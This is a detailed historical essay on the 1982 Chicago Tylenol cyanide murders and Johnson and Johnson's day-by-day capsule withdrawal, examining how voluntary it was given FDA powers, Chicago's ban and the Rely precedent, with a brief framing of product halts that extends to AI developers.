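# The 1982 Tylenol Withdrawal and When Companies Halt Products Voluntarily

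## Tylenol, Johnson and Johnson and the Chicago poisonings

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in and around Chicago died after taking capsules of Extra-Strength Tylenol, a common painkiller, that someone had filled with potassium cyanide. Within a week of the first deaths, Johnson and Johnson, the parent company of Tylenol's manufacturer, withdrew an estimated 31 million bottles of the capsules across the United States without a federal order. The deaths led American drug companies to make seals and shrink wrap standard on bottles sold over the counter, and Congress made product tampering a federal crime. Teachers of public relations still use the company's response as a model.

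### The drug and its maker

Tylenol's active ingredient is acetaminophen, which most countries call paracetamol. It relieves pain and lowers fever. McNeil Laboratories, a family firm, introduced the brand in 1955 as a fever medicine for children, partly to avoid competing with aspirin, and sold it in a box that looked like a red fire truck. Johnson and Johnson bought McNeil in 1959, and Tylenol went on sale without a prescription the following year. By 1982 a subsidiary, McNeil Consumer Products, was making Tylenol capsules at plants in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania, and Round Rock, Texas.

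*The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), a Fortune article published two months after the deaths, describes how McNeil built the brand. From 1960 the company promoted Tylenol to doctors and pharmacists as an alternative for people who got upset stomachs from aspirin. It did not begin advertising aggressively to the public until about 1975. By 1982 Tylenol had 35% of a painkiller market worth $1 billion a year, and McNeil's executives were confident that its share would pass 50% by 1986.

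Johnson and Johnson sold $5.4 billion of health care goods a year through some 150 companies. Tylenol alone brought in an estimated 7% of its worldwide sales in 1981 and 15% to 20% of its profits, so a dollar of Tylenol sales earned between two and three times as much profit as the average dollar of sales across the group.

Any drug company could make acetaminophen. Bristol-Myers sold it as Datril and American Home Products as Anacin-3. McNeil's advantage was the Tylenol name and the trust people had in it. James Burke, the chairman of Johnson and Johnson, attributed that trust to people first taking Tylenol in a hospital or on a doctor's advice.

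Very few customers connected that trust with the parent company. Johnson and Johnson used its own name on only a few goods, such as baby products and Band-Aids, and according to its own surveys, less than 1% of consumers knew before the poisonings that it owned Tylenol. Within two months of the deaths, more than 47% knew. Before September 1982, trouble with Tylenol might not have spread to the parent company, but that protection disappeared quickly once the news broke. Burke told Moore that the growing involvement of the Johnson and Johnson name was one of the things bothering him.

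Only weeks before the poisonings, at the annual planning review after Labor Day, the executives were marveling at how well their most profitable brands were doing. Burke asked offhand what would happen if something went wrong with one of them, such as Tylenol. His colleagues teased him for worrying, and nobody in the room could think of a threat.

Tylenol came as tablets and as capsules. A tablet is a solid piece of compressed drug, but the capsules of the time were gelatin shells with powder inside, and a person could pull one open, replace the powder and close it again without leaving an obvious mark. The bottle had no seal, only a wad of cotton under the cap. Capsules made up 35% to 40% of the Tylenol line, and the relatively expensive Extra-Strength capsules had added a good deal to revenues. The company therefore had strong commercial reasons to keep the form of the drug that was easiest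 to poison.

### Seven deaths and a shared lot number

Chicago magazine's 2012 oral history of the case remains a good guide to the order of events, though the people in it were speaking thirty years later.

Early on Wednesday, September 29, 1982, 12-year-old Mary Kellerman woke up feeling sick and took some Tylenol. She collapsed in the bathroom and died that morning at a hospital in Elk Grove Village, a suburb northwest of Chicago. Around noon in nearby Arlington Heights, Adam Janus, a 27-year-old postal worker who had stayed home with what felt like a cold, took two capsules from a bottle he had just bought and collapsed within minutes. Thomas Kim, director of the intensive care unit where staff tried to revive him, thought he had probably died of a heart problem. Janus's relatives gathered at his house that afternoon to plan the funeral. His brother Stanley, 25, had back pain and took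 two capsules from the same bottle, and Stanley's wife Theresa, 19, took two more. Both collapsed. Stanley died that evening and Theresa two days later.

Two women in two other suburbs also collapsed on Wednesday and died on Thursday: Mary Reiner, 27, who had given birth a week before, and Mary McFarland, 31, who had a headache at work. Paula Prince, a 35-year-old flight attendant, bought her bottle at a Walgreens in Chicago on Wednesday night after landing at O'Hare. Police found her body in her apartment on Friday.

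The victims were spread over several towns and hospitals, so no single doctor or police force could see the pattern. Helen Jensen, the public health nurse for Arlington Heights, saw it first. On Wednesday evening a fire lieutenant called her to the hospital, where she questioned Adam Janus's widow about everything the family had done that day. She then went to the house with police officers and Nick Pishos, an investigator for the Cook County medical examiner. She found the bottle of Tylenol there and, according to Chicago's public television station WTTW, a receipt from the same day in the garbage. Six capsules were missing from the bottle, and three people had collapsed after taking two each.

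Jensen brought the bottle back to the hospital and told the doctors and police that it was the cause. They did not believe her. She later told CBS News that they had laughed at her, and she thought this was partly because she was a nurse, a woman and wearing shorts.

But Pishos had a second bottle to compare. Paramedics in Elk Grove Village had kept the one from the Kellerman house, for no reason anyone later remembered, and the police there brought it to him. Both bottles had the same control number, MC2880. Edmund Donoghue, the county's deputy chief medical examiner, told Pishos over the phone to open both and smell them. Both smelled strongly of almonds, a sign of cyanide. It was partly luck that Pishos noticed, since Donoghue estimated that only about half of people can detect the odor.

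Kim had meanwhile settled on cyanide by ruling out other causes, and had sent blood samples to an outside laboratory, which confirmed it at about one in the morning. He recalled the amount as 100 or 1,000 times a lethal dose, which should be treated as a rough figure. The county's toxicologists tested the 44 capsules left in the Janus bottle and found that four contained cyanide, at nearly three times a fatal amount. Later that morning, Thursday, September 30, less than a day after Adam Janus collapsed, the medical examiner's office held a press conference and warned the public not to take Tylenol for the time being.

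### Two plants, one city

The shared control number raised the possibility that the poison had entered at the factory. This was the worst explanation for McNeil because it would have made the company the source of the deaths, and any bottle from the same plant, anywhere in the country, might have been lethal.

By the end of Thursday, McNeil's executives were convinced that the factory was not to blame. They had three reasons, according to Moore. An amount of cyanide small enough to go unnoticed in a mixing machine would have been too diluted to do much harm. Pills from a contaminated batch would have turned up all over the country, but the deaths were confined to the Chicago area. The samples tested from lot MC2880 were also normal.

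These arguments were sensible, but the people making them badly needed them to be true, and one of McNeil's early assurances had already proved wrong. David Collins, the executive Burke had sent to take charge, asked on arrival whether there was any cyanide on the premises, and McNeil's managers told him there was none. Later that day he learned that the quality laboratory next to the plant used cyanide to test raw materials, and the next morning the company had to correct what it had told the press.

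The company got better evidence early on Friday, October 1, when it learned that the sixth victim's capsules came from a lot made in Round Rock, Texas. If the poisoning had happened during manufacture, someone would have had to reach the product in both Pennsylvania and Texas, and every contaminated bottle would then have had to end up in the same metropolitan area, which was close to impossible. The call about Round Rock woke Collins at three in the morning, and he admitted that he did not see its significance. He thought only that he now had two lots to recall instead of one.

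Investigators concluded that someone tampered with the bottles after they had left the plants. EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol* describes the theory that someone took bottles from store shelves, filled a few capsules in each with cyanide and put the bottles back. The contaminated bottles that police traced came from several stores in the city and its suburbs, which fits this theory.

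Johnson and Johnson was therefore in an unusual position for a company facing a recall. Its factories had not caused the poisonings, and its engineers had no defect to repair. But a stranger could poison the product in a few minutes, and the company had no quick way of knowing which bottles in shops and homes had been tampered with.

### An unsolved case

No one has ever been charged with the murders. The best-known suspect, James Lewis, sent Johnson and Johnson a letter demanding $1 million to stop the killing. He served more than twelve years in prison for the letter, always denied the poisonings and died in 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Idaho case may be connected to the 1982 Tylenol murders, officials say* (2026). In the Chicago magazine history, officials who worked on the original investigation disagree about him. Tyrone Fahner, attorney general of Illinois in 1982, still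 believes Lewis was involved, though investigators could never place him in Chicago at the right time. Richard Brzeczek, then the city's police superintendent, dismisses Lewis as an opportunist who had nothing to do with the deaths.

In September 2026 the sheriff's office of Ada County, Idaho, announced a possible connection to Mathew Betkouski, a chemist who killed himself with cyanide in a Boise church in December 1982. Fox 32 Chicago's *Arlington Heights police respond to 'possible connection'* reported that the office had no direct evidence and declined to name him as a suspect. The detective behind the lead conceded in Idaho News 6's *The Tylenol Murders* that there was no "smoking gun," and the case remains open.

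### Withdrawal, recall and halt

People use several words for what Johnson and Johnson did, not all with the same meaning. A withdrawal is the removal of a product from sale and from customers' hands, and the term covers all of the company's action in 1982. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Held Liable for Tylenol Recall*, a report on a later insurance dispute, dates that action from September 30 to October 7.

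Regulators and the public use the word "recall" for calling back goods that a company has already distributed. In February 1986, after a woman in Yonkers, New York, died from cyanide in Tylenol capsules, the company asked stores to take capsules off the shelves and consumers to stop using them. According to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, Burke told reporters that this was different from a national recall, in which the company would ask everybody to send the capsules back. He added that even in 1982 a surprising number of consumers had not wanted to return theirs. A product can therefore be gone from stores while much of it remains in people's homes.

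A halt is broader than either. It means any stop to making, selling, training or running a product, whether or not the company retrieves the units it has already released. A manufacturer that shuts down a production line has halted the product, even if buyers keep every item sold. The definition includes training and running so that it covers artificial intelligence (AI). A developer can stop training a model that no customer has ever used, or switch off one that many people use, without having any physical units to retrieve.

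Any of these steps counts as voluntary if no binding legal order requires it, even if the company is under other heavy pressure.

The question is whether the Tylenol withdrawal shows when a company will halt a product voluntarily, and whether the answer also applies to companies that develop AI. One company's conduct in one week cannot establish that a responsible company will give up a profitable product when lives are at stake, though the case is famous because it seems to show this. It does provide a detailed record of what the executives knew, what they stood to lose by stopping or continuing, and who was pressing them either way. Other withdrawals can then be used to check whether similar conditions led to similar decisions.

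## What was stopped, day by day

Johnson and Johnson's withdrawal began on Thursday, September 30, 1982, with a single production lot, and did not cover every Tylenol capsule in the United States until the following Tuesday. The company's executives acted several times over those six days, each time on different information, though later accounts often describe a single order. Until Tuesday, people in most of the country could still buy Extra-Strength capsules.

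### Thursday: one lot

Staff at Johnson and Johnson's headquarters in New Brunswick, New Jersey, got the news from a reporter. At around ten in the morning, Jim Ritter of the Chicago Sun-Times called to ask about Tylenol's history and sales. A public relations deputy passed the question on to McNeil, where the director of communications had already heard about poisonings in Chicago. Ritter called again after learning that his editor wanted the story because the medical examiner's office was blaming three deaths on cyanide in Tylenol capsules. According to Moore, when the call reached the top floor, a member of the executive committee asked whether it was a hoax.

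Donoghue, the deputy chief medical examiner, phoned McNeil's executives before his press conference, and they had learned of the poisonings only a short time earlier, according to the Chicago newspaper Windy City Word.

Collins had been McNeil's chairman for about a month when Burke put him in charge. He flew the 60 miles to Fort Washington in the company helicopter with a lawyer, a public relations aide and a security man, while a second group took a company plane to Chicago. At McNeil he found managers running between banks of telephones. They wrote each new report on large sheets of paper and pinned them to the walls, until sheets listing victims, lot numbers, stores and shipping routes covered the room. Many of the reports were false. Collins wanted someone of his own on the scene, so he called a former college roommate who practiced law in Chicago and sent him to the medical examiner's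 office.

The company's only solid fact was the shared lot number, MC2880, so it began with that lot. The Harvard Crimson's *Three Die After Taking Cyanide-Tainted Tylenol* (1982), a report on the first day, describes the lot as 93,400 bottles of 50 capsules each, or nearly 4.7 million capsules. McNeil had distributed it east of the Mississippi and in the Dakotas, Nebraska and part of Wyoming. A company spokesman told people not to buy or take anything from the lot until further notice. He said the company had no evidence that any other product was contaminated, so all other lots of Extra-Strength capsules stayed on sale, along with the tablets.

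Others went further than the manufacturer that first day. Donoghue, a county official, did not know how far the contamination had spread, and he told reporters that "we don't think anybody should be taking Extra-Strength Tylenol at all." Two large chains, Jewel Food-Osco Drugs and Walgreens, chose to stop selling the product in their Midwest stores while Illinois officials were still deciding whether to order it off the shelves.

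Companies normally recall a product by lot when they suspect a manufacturing fault, because everything in a lot has gone through the same machines with the same ingredients. On Thursday morning such a fault was still possible. But if someone was poisoning bottles in stores, bottles from other lots might be just as dangerous. By that evening McNeil's executives had largely ruled out the factory, yet the halt still covered only the one lot. It was already too narrow, since at least one victim had taken capsules from a different lot.

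### Friday to Sunday: the Chicago area

The company learned this from the call about Round Rock early on Friday, October 1. That day it stopped limiting the recall to particular lots in greater Chicago and recalled all Extra-Strength Tylenol there.

The date of that regional recall comes from HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves*, an article written decades later by the publisher of a legal database. The date is a little uncertain because the article also puts the medical examiner's press conference on Friday, a day late. Friday is still plausible for the recall, because the company learned that day that a single lot could not explain the deaths.

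Thursday's recall covered a small part of the product across more than half the country, while Friday's covered the whole Extra-Strength line in one metropolitan area. Friday's recall was much better suited to a poisoner who went from store to store. It also let the company keep selling Extra-Strength capsules from other lots everywhere else.

The evidence for limiting the withdrawal to the Chicago area was fairly good. By Sunday officials had tested thousands of capsules in California, Arizona, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas without finding any cyanide, according to Past Daily's *October 3, 1982*, which summarizes an ABC Radio bulletin from that day. Meanwhile, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators found seven cyanide-filled capsules at a drugstore in the Chicago suburb of Schaumburg. The Christian Science Monitor's *FBI probes Tylenol contamination* (1982), published on Monday,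 described them as the first recovered from a store shelf.

The Schaumburg capsules are the best argument for what the company did on Friday. Whoever bought that bottle could have been the eighth victim, and a warning limited to lot MC2880 would have protected them only if the bottle came from that lot.

The company stopped advertising nationally before it stopped selling nationally. The ABC bulletin reported that television commercials for Extra-Strength Tylenol had gone off the air across the country by Sunday, and a much later Retro Report account credits the company with pulling them. This step was easy because the company could reverse it at any time, and few advertisers would have wanted a cheerful headache commercial running next to news of the deaths. But for a couple of days, the company was in the odd position of still selling a product in most states that it was no longer willing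 to promote anywhere in the country.

### Monday and Tuesday: strychnine in California

On Monday, October 4, Burke went to Washington to meet the FBI and the FDA. He had begun to argue for recalling all Extra-Strength capsules nationwide, but both agencies advised him not to rush. The national recall came a day later, after news from California.

A man in California had fallen ill after taking Tylenol capsules that contained strychnine, a different poison from the one used in Chicago. On Tuesday a McNeil spokesman announced that two bottles of Extra-Strength Tylenol from a drugstore in Oroville, about 75 miles north of Sacramento, contained strychnine. *Search for Tylenol killers continuing* (1982), a wire report in the Texas student newspaper The Battalion, also quoted Illinois Attorney General Fahner, who saw no link between the California poisoning and the Chicago deaths.

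Fahner was probably right, but a separate poisoner was still bad news for the company, because the case for keeping capsules on sale outside Chicago depended on the danger coming from one person in one place. If a second person had copied the first within days, the danger came from the unsealed bottle, which McNeil sold everywhere. Its cardboard carton had no seal either, according to an FDA description that HeinOnline quotes, and all of this met the federal requirements of the time.

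Tampering was not new in California either. The same page of The Battalion reported that the FBI was investigating at least ten cases of tampering with eye drops around Los Angeles over the previous ten months, though the bureau would not confirm it. A state health official counted about 200 calls since December, almost all of them false alarms. Still, in September the Thrifty Drug chain had removed Visine eye drops from its stores throughout the state because one woman thought they had burned her. Real cases were hard to tell from false ones that week. On the day Fahner spoke, a truck driver was found dead in Tennessee with three foil-wrapped Tylenol capsules on the seat beside him, and the authorities sent two of them to a laboratory.

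After the California case the FDA dropped its objection, and on Tuesday, October 5, the company announced a nationwide recall of Tylenol capsules. Burke had gone to Washington to argue for recalling only Extra-Strength capsules, but Moore describes Tuesday's recall as covering all Tylenol capsules.

The company also stopped production, but sources disagree about when. EBSCO places the halt alongside the recall of the first lot and describes it as a halt to Extra-Strength Tylenol. Ultimate70s' *Tuesday October 5, 1982* (1982), which summarizes the New York Times' news for that day, reports that the company announced the halt together with the national recall. The Times' reporting is the better guide because it dates from that week. McNeil may well have shut down some of its machines earlier, while it was still checking the plant, but it announced the halt publicly on Tuesday.

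### What left the shelves and what stayed

The fullest list of the company's actions comes from a lawsuit in which McNeil later tried to make its insurers pay for the recall. *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co* (Barry, 1986), the federal court opinion that rejected the claim, states that between September 30 and October 7, Johnson and Johnson withdrew Tylenol capsules and "certain other McNeilab products" in the United States and seven foreign countries. Judge Barry did not name the other products or the countries.

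New Zealand may have been one of the seven. People there handed in capsules after the scare, and by October 19 the Health Department had tested about half of them. *Poison panic grips U.S.A* (1982), in New Zealand's The Press, reported that the department had found neither cyanide nor strychnine, even though some of the capsules came from the same batch as contaminated ones in California. That suggests the strychnine, like the cyanide, was added after the capsules left the factory.

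Tablets stayed on sale throughout. HeinOnline's article says the company recalled "all Tylenol products" on October 5, and other retellings make the same claim. But Moore, writing that November, and the New York Times' coverage from the day both refer to capsules. The company was also offering customers Tylenol tablets in exchange for their capsules, which it could hardly have done while pulling the tablets from stores.

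The company withdrew only the capsules, and it never took the whole Tylenol brand off the market or planned to. It kept selling products that made up well over half of the line, including the prescription version with codeine, whose sales Moore did not expect to suffer. Limiting the halt to capsules was reasonable, since tablets are much harder to poison, but it also meant that people could still buy Tylenol in stores the day after the national recall.

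Barry's end date of October 7 can also be misleading. It ends the period in which the company launched its measures, some of which took much longer to finish. One was new packaging, which the company did not show to the public until November. Stores and customers must also have been sending bottles back well after the first week of October.

### How the company carried it out

After the company announced a recall, pharmacists and store clerks did most of the physical work, taking bottles off the shelves as some had been doing since Thursday. The company sent thousands of letters to the trade and bought the bottles back from retailers and consumers. Buying back the bottles and shipping them to disposal points made up most of the recall's estimated $100 million cost. According to Barry, the company tested the capsules it got back and destroyed products that were not in tamper-resistant packaging.

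Reaching people who already had Tylenol at home was harder than clearing store shelves, because nobody had a list of the customers. Chicago police drove through the streets broadcasting warnings over loudspeakers. The company set up a telephone hotline and offered a $100,000 reward for the culprit. It also advertised an exchange of capsules for tablets and gave customers coupons for the tablets. The exchange was a sensible way to get dangerous bottles out of homes because it gave people a reason to hand them over, and it also kept those people using Tylenol.

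The company's public message was slightly at odds with its recall. McNeil's president, Joseph Chiesa, wanted the public to understand that the trouble was limited to one part of the country and a few bottles, but by then the company was recalling capsules nationwide. Both positions were defensible, since there were few known poisonings but unsealed bottles were everywhere. Even so, a customer in Maine could reasonably have taken the recall more seriously than the reassurance.

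The press did more to spread the warning than anything the company could have paid for. In a later company survey, 94% of consumers knew that Tylenol was involved in the poisonings. Johnson and Johnson had previously been wary of reporters. It was known for politely declining to give figures for particular products, and its executives were still bitter about a report nine years earlier suggesting that asbestos had contaminated some of its baby powder. In 1982 it decided to answer questions, partly because reporters calling for comment often had newer and more accurate information than it did, and because it had no faster way to warn the public.

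The policy got an early test on Friday morning, when the public relations department had to correct the claim that there was no cyanide at the Fort Washington plant. Moore thinks this embarrassed the company only briefly and that its openness made up for the damage. His article relies heavily on interviews with the company's executives, so he may be repeating their opinion of themselves. The timing certainly helped, because a few hours earlier the Round Rock lot had nearly cleared the factory of suspicion. If a reporter, rather than the company, had revealed the cyanide on Thursday afternoon, people would have had good reason to suspect the plant.

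### Thirty-one million bottles

Moore reports that Tuesday's recall covered 31 million bottles, with a retail value of more than $100 million. That widely remembered number is best understood as an estimate of how many bottles of capsules were in circulation when the company called them back, wherever they were. The first lot, halted on Thursday, was 93,400 bottles, or about 0.3% of that total.

Later accounts tend to treat the estimate as a count. EBSCO, for instance, describes a recall that had involved 31 million bottles "by the time it was completed." The company is very unlikely to have got that many back. Some customers would have thrown their capsules away, and others kept them. According to the Pink Sheet, the trade shared the reluctance that Burke later recalled among consumers.

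Neither Moore nor Barry says how many bottles came back or how many capsules the company tested. The test results made public cover only parts of the supply, such as the thousands of capsules from five western and southwestern states. The company was prepared to write off 31 million bottles, but the withdrawal protected the public only as far as people stopped taking the capsules, and nobody measured that directly.

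An estimated ten bottles were poisoned, assuming each dose found during the recall came from a separate bottle. Seven people died from five bottles, since three members of the Janus family shared one. Barry notes that three more potentially lethal doses of cyanide turned up in Extra-Strength bottles in the Chicago area during the recall, although McNeil mentioned only two in its own complaint. The other two poisoned bottles were from Oroville.

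All seven victims had taken their capsules before the company recalled anything, and Barry records no further deaths after the withdrawal. The slow start therefore does not seem to have killed anyone, though this was partly luck, since a poisoned bottle was sitting on a shelf in Schaumburg. About ten of an estimated 31 million bottles are known to have been poisoned, or roughly one in three million, and the company could not find them without recalling the rest.

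## In what sense the withdrawal was voluntary

No federal official ordered Johnson & Johnson to withdraw Tylenol, and under the drug laws of 1982 the FDA had no power to do so. The withdrawal was voluntary in that sense, but the outside pressure on a company to halt a product can vary widely. At one end, a company stops selling a product although nobody outside has asked it to. More often it stops under informal pressure, when officials, stores and reporters are already telling people not to buy the product. A regulator can also formally request a withdrawal, which has no legal force but usually carries the threat of stronger action. At the other end, a court, an agency, a state or a city issues a binding order, and the company can decide only how to comply.

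After a second contaminated bottle turned up near Yonkers in 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Ban Widens After 2nd Tainted Jar Is Found* reported that eight states, including New York, California and Florida, had banned the sale of Tylenol capsules. Health officials in four others, including Georgia, had only asked retailers to remove them. Selling the capsules was therefore illegal in Florida but only against official advice in Georgia. In 1982 the pressure also varied from place to place and from day to day, so no single label fits the whole withdrawal.

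### What the FDA could do

Under guidelines the FDA published in 1978, companies carried out recalls voluntarily. A company could start a recall itself, or the agency could formally request one if a product was dangerous and the company had not acted. FDA staff then rated the danger, from Class I for products that could cause serious harm or death to Class III for those unlikely to hurt anyone, and monitored the recall. Companies usually complied with a request, partly because the agency could take further action if they refused.

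The FDA could warn the public whenever it saw an imminent danger to health. It could also ask a federal court to order the goods seized or to bar the company from shipping them, and it could ask the judge to include a recall. A warning could be issued within hours. A seizure applied only to particular goods in particular places, so it was poorly suited to millions of bottles in stores and homes across the country.

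In court the agency would also have had to show that the product broke the law. The capsules filled with cyanide did, but nearly all of the 31 million bottles contained exactly what the label listed, in packaging that met federal requirements, so FDA lawyers would have had trouble proving a violation. In this respect Johnson and Johnson was freer to refuse than a company that had made a bad batch.

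Under FDA rules, a recall is the removal or correction of a product that violates the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. If the violation is minor or there is none, the agency calls the removal a market withdrawal. Its public guidance gives the example of a product removed because of tampering, with no sign of a problem in manufacturing or distribution. By that definition, the 1982 Tylenol removal was probably a market withdrawal, although those involved called it a recall.

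Congress has since given the FDA power to order recalls of several kinds of product, including medical devices, food, controlled substances (since 2018) and cosmetics (since 2022). Controlled substances are drugs whose sale the government restricts because people may abuse them. Codeine is one, so the FDA could order a recall of Tylenol with codeine. It still cannot order recalls of ordinary painkillers. If someone poisoned Extra-Strength Tylenol in 2026, the agency would again have to ask the company for a recall and go to court if the company refused.

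### Chicago acts before the company

Johnson and Johnson did not decide whether the public heard about the poisonings. When Donoghue phoned McNeil's executives before his press conference on Thursday, September 30, they asked whether he had to name Tylenol and whether that was a little premature. According to Windy City Word, he asked them to suggest something better, and they admitted they could not. He then named Tylenol at the press conference.

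The company itself decided to recall lot MC2880 that day, but it did so under heavy informal pressure. Donoghue and two Midwestern drugstore chains were already going further. Stores farther away were reacting too. A photograph published with Moore's article shows a clerk in New York City taking Tylenol off a pharmacy's shelves that Thursday.

On Friday the pressure became national. *Friday October 1, 1982* (1982), another of Ultimate70s' summaries of the New York Times, reports that the FDA warned consumers across the country to stop using Extra-Strength capsules until investigators could trace the source of the cyanide. Issuing a warning was the only power the agency could use without going to a judge. The company added the second contaminated lot to its recall, which brought the total to more than 264,000 bottles, and extended the recall to all Extra-Strength Tylenol around Chicago. Elsewhere,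 it was still willing to sell capsules that the FDA was telling people not to take.

Officials in Illinois went further than the FDA. Fahner, the attorney general, told people not to use their Tylenol and to throw it away or put it in a plastic bag. Burke called him early in the investigation to ask how the company could help. Fahner recalled forty years later that he had one request: "Pull all your product from the shelf." Burke took a few days to agree. A company could not easily ignore a request from the state's chief legal officer, who was also leading the murder investigation, even though it was not a formal request under the FDA's guidelines.

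Chicago's mayor, Jane Byrne, ordered Tylenol off the city's shelves rather than requesting its removal. After police found Paula Prince's body, Byrne announced the death on live television at midnight on Friday night. Windy City Word reports that she banned the sale and distribution of Tylenol in the city the next morning, Saturday, October 2. The Caucus Blog (2019) dates her announcement of the removal from stores to Friday night. On either account, the city acted about three days before the company's national recall.

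The ban covered every Tylenol product, and the company tried to stop it. Mayor Byrne had summoned Paul Noland, the lawyer and former roommate whom Collins had sent to the medical examiner's office two days earlier. Noland phoned Collins, who was in an emergency board meeting, and the executives quickly agreed to support removing Extra-Strength capsules but oppose a full ban, because it would prevent hospitals from using Tylenol with codeine. The objection was commercial as well as medical, though it was medically reasonable, since nobody had found poison in that product. Collins knew Byrne slightly because her late husband had been his older brother's best friend, and he made the case to her himself, but she refused, though in a friendly way.

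Chicago is therefore the one place where the company clearly faced a binding order. That order went further than anything the company did voluntarily, because it also banned the tablets, which the company kept selling in the rest of the country. The city also did much of the collecting. The Southeast Missourian's *Extra strength scare* reports that 1,300 volunteers went around warning residents. Police officers and health department messengers took the bottles to the city's public health laboratories, where Michael Petros was a section chief. Petros recalls in *People, politics and poison* that staff there worked twelve-hour shifts through the weekend, pulling capsules apart by hand to look for crystals.

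The company took some steps that nobody seems to have demanded. It pulled its television commercials and stopped making capsules, although FDA investigators had gone to the Pennsylvania plant only to gather information. These were the most voluntary decisions of the week, but they cost relatively little because few people would have bought the capsules anyway.

### Burke's account of the advice from Washington

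The best evidence that the national recall was the company's own idea comes from Burke. He told Moore that the FBI and the FDA both advised him against it when he went to Washington on Monday, October 4. The FBI thought a national recall would show the poisoner that he was winning and could bring a major corporation to its knees. The FDA argued that it might cause more public anxiety than it would relieve. The FDA changed its mind a day later, after the strychnine case.

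If this is right, federal officials were pressing the company on Monday to keep selling. But Burke was describing his own meetings, and his story flatters him by making his company look more cautious than the government. A 2022 Chicago Tribune investigation, reposted by Windy City Word, contradicts him, reporting that the FDA "was pushing for a nationwide recall" of Extra-Strength capsules while the company's executives were still debating their strategy. It gives no source for this, and neither article cites a record of the Monday meeting.

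The FDA's behavior that week fits either version. It had already told the whole country to stop taking the capsules, so it had no obvious reason to want them left in stores. But a warning that applies only until investigators find the source is a much smaller step than a national recall, and the agency was worried about panic, so it could well have told Burke to wait. Bill Grigg, an FDA spokesman, told the Tribune that the agency received about 5,000 calls in a couple of days, many from people who had no other painkiller in the house. On Friday he said on the television program *Nightline* that the tampering had not happened at McNeil's plants. He later admitted he had known that more investigation was needed, but he also knew that people were panicking.

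The two accounts may also describe different days. The Tribune's sentence comes in a passage about Friday, while Burke was talking about Monday. By then, tests in five western and southwestern states had found no cyanide. Officials could have changed their minds over the weekend or disagreed with one another.

Burke's version is probably right in outline. He gave it in a national magazine within two months of the events, when the officials concerned could easily have contradicted him and his company needed the FDA's goodwill. Johnson & Johnson's *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982), sent to the Secretary of Health and Human Services on November 3, warmly thanks the FDA for its professionalism. It does not mention any disagreement over the recall, but a letter of thanks would be unlikely to mention one.

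Even by Burke's account, he waited until the FDA agreed before withdrawing Tylenol. Nobody forced the decision on him, but it was closer to a joint decision than the usual story of a company acting alone suggests.

### How much choice was left by Tuesday

By Tuesday, October 5, the company could no longer choose to keep selling Extra-Strength capsules as before. The FDA had told people nationwide not to take them, selling them was illegal in Chicago, the Illinois attorney general wanted them removed, and some stores had already cleared their shelves. No account from that week includes a nationwide count of those stores, so it is impossible to tell how much of the recalled stock would otherwise have stayed on sale. On Monday, stores in California and New York, for example, could probably still sell the capsules.

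If the company had refused, more bans would probably have followed. In 1986, eight states imposed bans within about a week of a single death. Officials might have moved more slowly in 1982, since those in 1986 had the Chicago murders to learn from. But after Oroville, the 1982 officials could have cited poisoned bottles in two states.

The company could still decide who would pay and what would happen to the bottles. A store that takes a product off the shelf can put it back a month later, or return it and argue about the bill. No mayor or retailer had required Johnson and Johnson to buy back the capsules, and nobody had told it to offer customers tablets in exchange for the capsules they had at home. The buyback and the exchange were therefore the most voluntary parts of the withdrawal, as well as the most expensive. The company is usually praised for deciding to stop selling the capsules,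 but it had the least control over that decision.

The company's lawyers later had reason to play down how voluntary the withdrawal had been. Its liability policy covered sums that it "shall be obliged to pay" because of legal liability, and McNeil argued that the recall qualified because it had spared the insurers further lawsuits. Barry thought the company was trying to "pass the buck" for its own actions. She pointed out that Johnson and Johnson had acted without consulting its insurers and had denied from the first day that it was liable for anything, so it could hardly have believed it was reducing a liability. It had once carried recall insurance but had dropped it because of the cost.

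### Rely, two years earlier

Procter and Gamble's 1980 withdrawal of Rely, a highly absorbent tampon, also counts as voluntary. That September, the Centers for Disease Control compared women who had suffered toxic shock syndrome, a rare bacterial illness that can kill within days, with healthy women. About 70% of the sick women had used Rely, compared with roughly a quarter of the healthy ones. Newspapers soon reported the finding, and FDA officials pressed the company to act. Procter and Gamble asked outside scientists to review the evidence, and they could not clear the product. On September 22 the company announced that it was taking Rely off the market.

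Four days later Procter and Gamble signed a consent agreement with the FDA. It promised to buy back unused Rely tampons and pay for advertisements telling women to stop using them, but denied that the product was defective or that the company had broken any law. Tampons counted as medical devices, and under a 1976 law the FDA could order a manufacturer to notify users of a dangerous device and to repair it, replace it or refund the price. Because of this power, Procter and Gamble probably could not have refused for long.

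Both companies could have said in a press release that they acted voluntarily, out of caution, and admitted no fault, but the pressure on them was very different. The evidence in the Rely case was against the product itself, and the regulator wanted it off the market and had the legal authority to back that up. In the Tylenol case, the evidence pointed to a criminal, and the FDA had weaker powers and may not have wanted a national recall until the day it happened. The Tylenol recall was clearly the freer of the two, but Burke's position was still much like Procter and Gamble's in that his company acted after a warning from the FDA, a request from a state attorney general and a ban in the city where most of the attention was.

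Procter and Gamble had withdrawn Rely, a national brand, only two years before the Tylenol withdrawal. This also casts doubt on the common claim, made in Windy City Word, that the 1982 action was the first mass recall in American history. Burke and his colleagues almost certainly knew about the Rely withdrawal.

### The packaging rule and the tampering law

New packaging was partly the company's own idea, but it would soon have been required anyway. On Monday, October 4, the day before the national recall, the Chicago City Council passed an ordinance on the packaging of medicines sold in the city. The Cook County Board soon required safety seals on food, all medicines and some cosmetics. By Tuesday, according to Ultimate70s, the federal government and the drug industry were planning to press for tamper-resistant packaging on all nonprescription drugs.

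Manufacturers had good reason to want a federal rule, because a company selling nationwide might need different packages for different places if every city and county wrote its own. At a House of Representatives hearing two weeks after the first deaths, members criticized the FDA for never having considered the danger, and the industry itself asked for federal action, according to HeinOnline. Johnson & Johnson, which had just withdrawn a product without an order, also asked for a federal rule that would bind it and all its competitors. In its November letter, the company argued that a uniform regulation would restore consumer confidence and provide "a rational framework" for selling these drugs across the country.

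The FDA issued the rule on November 5, 1982, two days after the date on the letter. It required companies to package most nonprescription drugs so that a buyer could see whether someone had opened them, for example with a blister pack, a seal around the cap or a cap that breaks when opened. It did not require tamper-proof packages, which would have been impossible. The FDA revised the rule in 1989, and some later accounts, including *The Chicago Tylenol Murders* (Galvan, 2022), date the original requirement to that year. EBSCO's article on the murders (ten Bensel, 2019) says the rule was tightened in February 1989.

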